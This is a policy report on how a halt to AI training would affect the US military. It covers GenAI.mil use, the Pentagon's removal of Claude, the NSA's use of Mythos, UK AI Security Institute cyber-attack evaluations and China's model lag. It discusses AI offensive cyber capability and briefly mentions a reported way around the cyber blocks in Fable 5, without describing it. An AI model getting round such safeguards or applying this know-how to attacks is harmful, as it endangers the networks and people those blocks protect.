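A connection to data is of little use if the data are disorganized or their owner will not share them. The chief AI office's data projects already cover 800 sources, but the Defense Logistics Agency is still trying to establish one authoritative source for its supply data so that staff don't have to search several systems. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, and the agency hopes that better data will let it predict shortages earlier. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*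 describes both efforts but gives no completion date for either.

Greater access to data also creates a security problem. Garrett Lee, of the technology company Broadcom, gave the example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. Each may be harmless enough to keep on an unclassified network, but if a user asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the system could combine them into a list of military weaknesses that appears in no single document. The department might then have to restrict the system's access or move it to a classified network, and either step would delay some of the gains from better data.

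User skill accounts for another part of the gap. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that a pop-up urged staff to use AI on launch day, and some feared that someone had broken into the network. It describes a rollout without training or technical guidance, although the department advertised free courses from the start. Some staff found the tool handy for memos and slides but could not see how else it would help them. One official told Vincent that team members must now run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn "a different skill".

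### Hours saved as evidence of results

There is much less public evidence of what the platform achieves than of how many people use it. The department has claimed that staff are cutting many tasks "from months to days", but has not named the tasks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave the most specific figures at a conference on 6 November 2026. He said his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, to build an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

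Hetrick attributes these large savings to pairing people who know the work with people who know the technology, and did not mention waiting for a better model. However, MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives no error rates and does not identify the models. Hetrick's team also builds tools on Maven and a separate data platform, so the savings may not come from GenAI.mil at all. He was also describing his own team's successes, and presumably chose the best ones.

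Hours saved measure military value only indirectly. The 85 hours that the cyber soldiers gained are valuable if they spent them finding more intrusions, but much less so if the agent missed things that a person would have caught. A trial could give the same task to units with and without the agent and have experts check the results without knowing which unit produced them. Until the Pentagon publishes results from a test like this, its figures support the claim that existing models save time, but not that they improve decisions or operations.

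### How long the gains would last under a halt

The consequences of a halt depend on which part of the gap is holding a unit back:

| What holds the unit back | What could still improve after training stops | When the gains would end |
|---|---|---|
| An old model | Suppliers deliver the last releases | Within weeks for suppliers already on GenAI.mil, and later on classified networks |
| Security approval | Officials clear new suppliers and more sensitive networks | When they have cleared the backlog, perhaps after a year or two |
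| Missing connections | Programmers link the model to email and other software | When the useful links exist, probably after several years |
| Poor access to data | Offices share and clean their records | Not soon, since new records keep arriving |
| Lack of skill | Staff learn from courses and colleagues | When good practice has spread, although new staff still need training |

The time estimates are rough because the Pentagon has published no schedule for most of this work. The typical GenAI.mil user, who sends a couple of prompts a week, would probably gain more over the next two years from better connections and more practice than from a new model. An early freeze would be a tolerable loss for this user and might even help, because engineers would not have to keep testing the connections against new versions.

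The parts of the gap are not entirely separate, however. A more capable model can sometimes make up for a missing connection, for example by operating an old program through its screen as a person would. It may also understand a badly worded request, so the user needs less skill. A halt would remove these shortcuts, and the department would have to build the connections and train the staff itself. This is slower and more expensive, but it does not depend on model improvements that may not come.

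A stronger objection to relying on these gains is that they are finite. Hetrick's cyber task now takes 15 hours, so later improvements can save at most 15 more, compared with the 85 already saved. The same agent could help other units, but eventually they will all have it. After that, progress would have to come from new ways of using the model or from a model that can do things the current one cannot.

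A rival can also connect its existing models to more data, and if China kept training during an American halt, its armed forces could receive better models as well. Stanley had this kind of halt in mind when he called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach at an event on 23 September, where he also praised GenAI.mil's growth. His objection is consistent with the evidence that his own platform has much to gain from existing models, because those gains would make American staff more productive but would not ensure that they stayed ahead.

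The unused gains are smallest in units that already use frontier models. The NSA, for example, has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on an experimental basis. Specialists who have the newest model and can write their own software have less to gain from an inbox link or a beginners' course. Opponents also adapt fastest in the work these specialists do, so a freeze could hurt them within months while most of the department's 3 million people barely noticed it.

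## The removal of Anthropic's models from classified networks

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, the first frontier model on its classified networks. The removal began the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran and took about seven months. It is the closest public case to a test of what happens when armed forces lose a model they rely on. It annoyed many of Claude's users, but public accounts describe no operation that failed because of it. The case is an imperfect guide to a training moratorium, because the Pentagon gave up a model it already had and could replace it with others that were still improving.

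### The dispute and the designation

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which the company says the department began to insist on "all lawful uses" of Claude in September 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic was insisting on two limits: the military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. Hegseth objected to a supplier setting any limits, and pointed out that Raytheon does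 not tell the military how to use its missiles. The two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about who should set the limits on military use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

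### Seven months to replace one model

Before the break, one official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) predicted that disentangling the department from Anthropic would be extremely painful. At the end of February, xAI was the only competitor approved for classified settings, and it had been approved that same week.

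On 1 May the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department wanted to avoid being locked in to one supplier. Not all of the agreements provided a substitute for Claude, because Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly supply cloud computing and Nvidia mainly supplies chips.

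In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, a second letter told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the reversal to Hegseth's wish to punish Anthropic without harming the military. The reversal is weak evidence that the Air Force could not manage without Claude, because the second letter warned that the instructions could change again with the outcome of the litigation.

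Official statements about progress are hard to reconcile. In August, officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models, and that Maven no longer used it. On 10 September, Michael gave Vincent and other reporters a lower figure, about 90%, and said Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about a month after its own deadline.

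Several people familiar with the work disagreed with Michael about Maven. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, they said Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use the week before the October statement, for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. These people included former officials and contractors, whose knowledge may have been out of date. Michael had defended the ban in public for months and had a reason to present the move as nearly finished.

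The Pentagon had probably removed Claude from most of its operational systems by early October. That month, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the department had already replaced it with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Palantir operates Maven, so Sankar is not a neutral source. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", and not for supply-chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than Sankar's statement and leaves room for other uses, such as the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

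### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The broader law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever its motives. The Pentagon needed only one valid designation, so its ban stayed in force. The ruling does not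 stop the rest of the federal government from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

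Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that, during the litigation, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges relied instead on the original training and on updates the company might send later. A halt to training would reduce such updates but leave the existing restrictions in place. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do until Anthropic resolved the problem. A strict moratorium might limit such repairs if they required post-training.

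The National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary suppliers, because any company that can update its software or cut off an online service might count as a risk. It is less clear that this reasoning could apply to a company that only declines to train a successor model, since the product it has already sold would not change.

### What the switch cost and whether users preferred it

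The Pentagon does not appear to have published the total cost of the removal. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, called the expense "substantial" and estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished in about seven months, so either it hurried the approvals or most of its systems were easier to certify than those Saunders had in mind.

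Palantir had the largest known rebuilding job. Its engineers had created many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Prompts that work well with one model may work less well with another, so engineers normally have to retest each workflow.

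The removal slowed some staff immediately. In March an official told Military Times that people were using tools such as Excel to search large datasets by hand, which Claude had done before. Programmers complained about losing Claude Code, although one of the critics, a senior official, added that programmers should not depend on a single tool. How long these losses lasted is unknown.

The Pentagon did not lose Claude suddenly, because many staff kept using it while others prepared its replacement. Some delayed the change in the hope that the dispute would end. The lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if staff had lost access on 27 February. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the length of the process showed such models are "not just plug and play".

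Hegseth chose a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that a review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. A careful review would also have shown where Claude did work that its replacements could not, so his choice may be one reason so little is known about the effects of the removal.

Michael says users benefited from the change. In September he told reporters that people working with Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he cited no tests or surveys.

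There is little independent evidence. One contractor said in March that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but that was six months before Michael spoke, and the competing models had since changed. Contractors who had built their systems on Claude also had a reason to defend it. Two people cited by MyJoyOnline said some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely by October, but staff who had to give up Claude would have switched to another product whether or not they preferred it.

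Even if Michael is right about the users, they may have been comparing older and newer models rather than suppliers. He referred to newer versions of ChatGPT but did not say which version of Claude people remembered. If they compared a model from late summer with one from before the ban, they may simply have noticed several months of progress, the kind of improvement that a training moratorium would stop.

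### How far the case applies to a moratorium

Nearly all the known disruption came from switching models. Engineers rebuilt workflows, security staff approved new systems, and some analysts went back to spreadsheets. A moratorium would require none of this, because Maven could keep using the model its engineers wrote the prompts for.

A training moratorium would keep the Pentagon from getting the next model, and the Anthropic case is not evidence of how much harm that would do. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models that were at least roughly comparable, and their makers kept releasing better ones. It never had to work with the same model for a year while a rival's model improved.

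The case is evidence against the claim that armed forces can't tolerate anything less than the best model. Hegseth gave up the model that many of his own staff considered the best, in wartime, over the terms of a contract. He probably found this easier because the alternatives were close behind and likely to catch up. A defence secretary facing a moratorium could not expect a better model to arrive, and might be much more reluctant to give up the best one.

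### Several suppliers that all stop together

Michael thinks the Pentagon would have needed more suppliers even without the dispute. He called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", because that model might not have kept up with the frontier. He argued that the leading company changes every month or even every week, so the Pentagon should be able to use whichever is ahead.

If each of four suppliers had a 30% chance of falling badly behind in a given year, independently of the others, a department that bought from only one would run a 30% risk of being stuck with an outdated model. A department that bought from all four would be stuck only if all of them fell behind, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but buying from several suppliers does reduce the risk as long as the companies fail for separate reasons.

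A moratorium would stop all four suppliers from improving their models on the same day, so a contract with a fifth would not reduce the risk of losing access to improved models. The companies with agreements for classified networks are all American, so a national halt would bind every one of them. If China kept training, the only improving models would come from suppliers that the Pentagon would not trust with secret material.

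Michael's policy works much better against a pause by one company. Anthropic's current delay is an example, and the company may extend it beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. If the Pentagon still depended on Claude, it would have to wait too, but with several suppliers it can take the next model from OpenAI or Google.

| | Removal of Anthropic | Pause by one supplier | Halt by all American suppliers |
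|---|---|---|---|
| Models already in use | Staff give one up | Stay in use | Stay in use |
| Rebuilding and new approvals | Required for affected systems | Only if the department switches | None |
| Better models | Available from competitors | Available from competitors | None that the Pentagon would trust |
| Value of several suppliers | Provides a replacement | Keeps progress going | Provides backups and cross-checks |

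Having several suppliers would still be useful during a halt. If one went bankrupt or fell out with the government, the department could switch to another's existing model. This would add to the protection provided by the contract terms that clause 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires. Lockheed, one of the contractors that received the Air Force's letter, expected only "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model.

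Models from different companies also tend to make different mistakes. An analyst could put the same question to two of them and check the documents by hand wherever the answers disagreed. One model may detect a forged report that the other misses, which matters more when neither can improve. Using several models takes more work, because each needs its own security approval and each workflow needs testing on every model that might have to run it.

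## Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the department was removing the company's products. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The NSA breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence and helps protect the most sensitive American networks, and in both jobs its opponents are looking for flaws too. If their models improve and the NSA's do not, the agency's results get worse. Cyber operations are therefore probably the area where a moratorium is hardest to accept.

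### The exception to the Pentagon's ban

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, five weeks after Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a general release and gave access to about 40 organisations. Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of them. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model. Most of the other organisations were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

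By August, officials were calling the NSA's use of Mythos "experimental", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model to its needs. It remained unclear whether the NSA was using Mythos in live operations. The agency evidently values the model, but there is no public report that Mythos has gained it access to a foreign network.

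Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A senior official who had recently left the government told the newspaper that ending the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The official was talking about giving up a finished model, which a training moratorium would not require. But the reasoning also applies to a one-sided pause. If China trained a stronger model while American companies stopped training, the NSA would still have Mythos but lose some of the advantage that made it worth keeping.

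There is better evidence that Mythos found flaws in classified systems than there is for Senator Mark Warner's widely repeated account of how many it broke into and how fast. In June, Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test of internal networks. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an official who said that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems during such a test.

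### A short loss of the newest version

In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost the newest version of Mythos but may have kept the older one. This is about the closest publicly known case to a one-sided freeze in cyber work. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Trump administration ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had blocked from cyber tasks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the government had learned of a way around those blocks. To ensure it complied, the company switched off both models for every customer.

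A week after the order, some NSA analysts heard that they would lose access. One person told Defense One the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who corrected Warner said the NSA's test teams had lost Mythos altogether, because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. In *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) expected Mythos 5 to return to its users.

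No public account describes any NSA work that suffered, but the episode was a weak test of the agency's dependence on new models. The government lifted the controls 11 days after the analysts heard the news, when Mythos 5 was only three weeks old. Mythos 5 was also only modestly better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. An office that still had Mythos Preview would have lost little capability, and it had too little time to fall behind a rival.

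### What each new model added

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published clearer evidence of how much one model can differ from the next. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

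Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never reached the end. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

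An average gain of six steps can understate the improvement, because an attacker who gets stuck at step 16 does not control the network. A small gain in reliability can turn a long attack that usually fails into one that usually works. If every step had the same, independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. These percentages are only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another.

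The difference between 3 and 6 successes, in ten attempts each, could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by three or more about one time in eight. The later version's success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the November rate and nearly sixfold at the February rate. A country that stopped training new models while its rival continued could fall behind by that much in a year, if the two started level and the rival kept improving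 at either rate.

These estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. The institute has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, which makes it hard to measure how much better the model has become. The institute says it is unclear whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump.

Success in a simulation does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network. In the institute's tests, the attacker already has access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but it cannot say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The NSA's experiments concern "highly protected foreign networks", which the simulations do not cover.

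A model can also get better at cyber work without further training. Mythos Preview's results kept improving as the institute let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expects further gains beyond that. During a moratorium, the NSA could improve Mythos's results by running it for longer. A rival could do the same with its own models, so extra computing would preserve an advantage only for the side with more of it.

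### How repairs depend on the attacker's model

Defenders with the same model as an attacker can search their own systems, find roughly the same flaws the attacker would, and repair them. If the attacker gets a stronger model, it may find flaws that the defenders' model misses, so the defenders will not know to repair them.

Suppose an American network has 1,000 flaws. Today's model can find 600 of them, and a stronger model that nobody has trained yet could find those and another 200. American staff repair 50 known flaws a month. A rival that keeps training gets the stronger model after six months, and so do the Americans if they keep training too. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how many flaws the rival could find that the Americans had not repaired:

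| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides freeze | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States freezes | 600 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Neither side freezes | 600 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

A reciprocal freeze gives the defenders time to repair every flaw that either side can find. In a one-sided freeze, 200 flaws stay open indefinitely because only the rival's model can find them. Compared with continued training, stopping alone hurts the Americans only after the first year, because until then their staff are still busy with flaws they already know about. If neither side freezes, the number of open flaws reaches zero only because the example stops after one new model. If another arrived after 12 months and found 200 more flaws, the number would rise again to 400.

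The same reasoning applies to the NSA's attacks on foreign networks. In a reciprocal freeze, foreign defenders would gradually repair the flaws that Mythos can find. In a one-sided American freeze, foreign defenders could use better models to make these repairs, and foreign attackers could use them to find flaws that the Americans could not.

It is less certain that each stronger model finds many new flaws in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

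The evidence on Mythos's ability to find software flaws is mixed. Epoch AI found that the number of publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos had just become available, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for using it, so the organisations may have searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

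The curl result suggests that defenders can nearly exhaust the flaws that current models can find, which supports the case for a reciprocal freeze. It also suggests that a defender limited to an older model might still find some of the flaws a stronger model finds. The bigger danger in a one-sided freeze may be flaws that the defender knows about but considers harmless. Two companies that used Mythos said it could combine minor flaws into a serious one. A defender with an older model might put off fixing such flaws while an attacker with a newer model is already exploiting them.

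### The case for a defensive catch-up period

*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written before the Trump–Xi summit planned for May 2026, also proposes allowing time for repairs. The United States and China would agree on a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art. The United States would hold back first because it had the stronger model, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models took the lead.

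The essay does not say how long the period would last or whether training would stop. Companies could keep training but delay the release of a dangerous model, much as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected defenders first. Anthropic said that by early June its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that it was extending access to around 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

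Delaying a model's release gives defenders time only against outsiders who do not yet have it. The essay cites a forecast by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months, which would limit that time. A reciprocal training freeze would give defenders longer, because it would also delay the next model on both sides. Defenders could work through the flaws that existing models can find without a new model finding more.

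China would also benefit from the repairs, as the essay points out, because people around the world use much of the same software. This gives Beijing a reason to agree and the NSA a reason to hesitate, since repairing a widely used program protects American networks but may close a way into Chinese ones.

The essay argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. It proposes a limited commitment for the period before then, so it supports a general moratorium only indirectly.

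### Slow repairs and lost access

A catch-up period works only if defenders can repair flaws faster than they discover new ones. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A model can speed up some of this work, but an administrator may still have to wait months for permission to shut down a power station's control system and install the fix.

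American agencies faced a much larger repair in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption methods. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can also withstand quantum computers.

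This means replacing hardware as well as software, which is often slow and expensive. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told agencies to isolate and monitor any systems they could not repair immediately. A freeze would give agencies more time, but it could not protect data that adversaries have already copied and hope to decrypt later.

Some old systems cannot be repaired because the manufacturer has gone out of business or the equipment cannot accept new software. If 100 of the 600 findable flaws in the example were in such systems, those 100 would stay open however long a reciprocal freeze lasted. New software also brings new flaws. If programmers added 20 findable flaws a month, the backlog of 600 would shrink by only 30 a month and take 20 months to clear instead of 12.

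Counting flaws also exaggerates the benefit of an unfinished repair programme. An intruder may need only one flaw, so cutting the number from 600 to 100 makes the search harder but may not keep anybody out. But defenders usually repair the most dangerous flaws first, so the remaining 100 may be much less useful to an attacker.

The NSA's strongest objection to a reciprocal freeze may be that, if both sides complied, the agency could run out of new ways into Chinese networks. If China repaired every flaw that Mythos could find, the NSA would have no stronger model to look for others. The agency has other sources, including wiretaps, undersea cables and corporate partnerships, according to TechSpot, but these may not provide the same information. A freeze could also weaken one means of detecting violations of the freeze itself, since intelligence helps show whether a rival is keeping its promises.

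How serious this loss is depends on whether the United States has more to gain from safer networks at home or from access to foreign networks. The NSA is responsible for both, and there is not enough public evidence to compare them. Chinese hackers have already broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids, which is a good reason to give defence more weight. In a one-sided freeze, the agency would probably fall behind in both defence and foreign access.

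### Missions that a rival's model does not make harder

The Pentagon replaced Claude in intelligence analysis and programming but let the NSA keep Mythos, probably in part because Mythos was well ahead of other models at exploiting flaws. Exploiting flaws is also different work from intelligence analysis and programming.

Suppose an American supply office uses a model to predict when a squadron's helicopters will need new bearings. If the Chinese armed forces have a better model, the American predictions are no less accurate, because the bearings still wear out at the same rate. The better model may help China supply its own forces more efficiently, which could matter in a war.

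Most intelligence analysis is closer to logistics than to cyber operations, because a model that translates an intercepted message or searches old reports will do it equally well after a rival's model improves. But analysis is more exposed than logistics, because a better foreign model could produce more convincing forgeries or help an adversary hide the signs that analysts look for. An old model would keep most of its value for searching and summarising, but analysts would have to trust it less when an adversary had reason to deceive them.

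These missions also tolerate mistakes better than cyberattacks do. An analyst who finds an error in a summary can correct it and use the rest, and a supply officer can keep spare parts in case a prediction is wrong. In a 32-step attack, a single step the model can't complete may make the earlier ones useless. Small differences between models therefore matter more to a cyber unit than to most other military users.

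Exempting cyber models would weaken a moratorium in the same way as exempting companies' military training runs, because the cyber models are not separate products. Mythos belongs to the same Claude family as Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with the cyber abilities blocked.

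## China's military AI and how long a frozen American lead would last

If American companies stopped training new models and Chinese ones did not, the American advantage would last until Chinese models caught up and the Chinese armed forces had put them to use. Most public estimates put Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones. How long the Chinese armed forces take to field a new model is much less certain, and could be anything from a few weeks to a couple of years.

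### What the estimates of the gap measure

The lowest well-documented estimate of China's lag is four months. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by that much on average since January. Although this does not compare countries directly, it is a rough measure of the Chinese lag because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use but not download, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6, so China's closed models do not seem to be ahead of its open ones.

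The four-month figure also depends on a generous test, because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored about 153.5 in November. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

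This kind of lag measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The time Chinese models would need to reach the current American level matters more for a freeze. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored about 5 points more twenty weeks later. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take about seven months. This estimate is rough because the scores are uncertain by several points, but it suggests that China would need more than four months to catch up.

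The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber abilities. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including the 32-step attack that AISI also used to test Mythos. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI has few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, but long attacks are closer than short tasks to what a military cyber unit does.

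GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large jump of April 2026, so neither of AISI's figures shows when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares American and Chinese models directly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, which implies a four-month lag, the same as on AISI's short tasks.

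Americans often use a looser figure for the American lead, six months or less. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, attributes a range of three to six months to "some assessments" without describing the tests behind it. It adds that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of this size when it released its V4 model.

The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and exaggerate the difference. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. This gives no sign that the gap is still closing,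 though it doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

None of these estimates includes unreleased models. American companies sometimes withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it does not release. The real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

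### What the Chinese armed forces are known to use

There is little public evidence of the Chinese armed forces using a named language model. The clearest example is in healthcare rather than combat. DeepSeek has become part of the effort to modernise military healthcare, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research group, cited by The Cipher Brief.

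There is better evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has bought. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied contracts that suppliers had won for AI-related goods. It found that state-owned companies still lead this market, but that newer vendors play a substantial role. Some research institutions without well-documented links to the defence sector also win contracts for products with clear military uses. A contract shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not that soldiers use the product or that it works.

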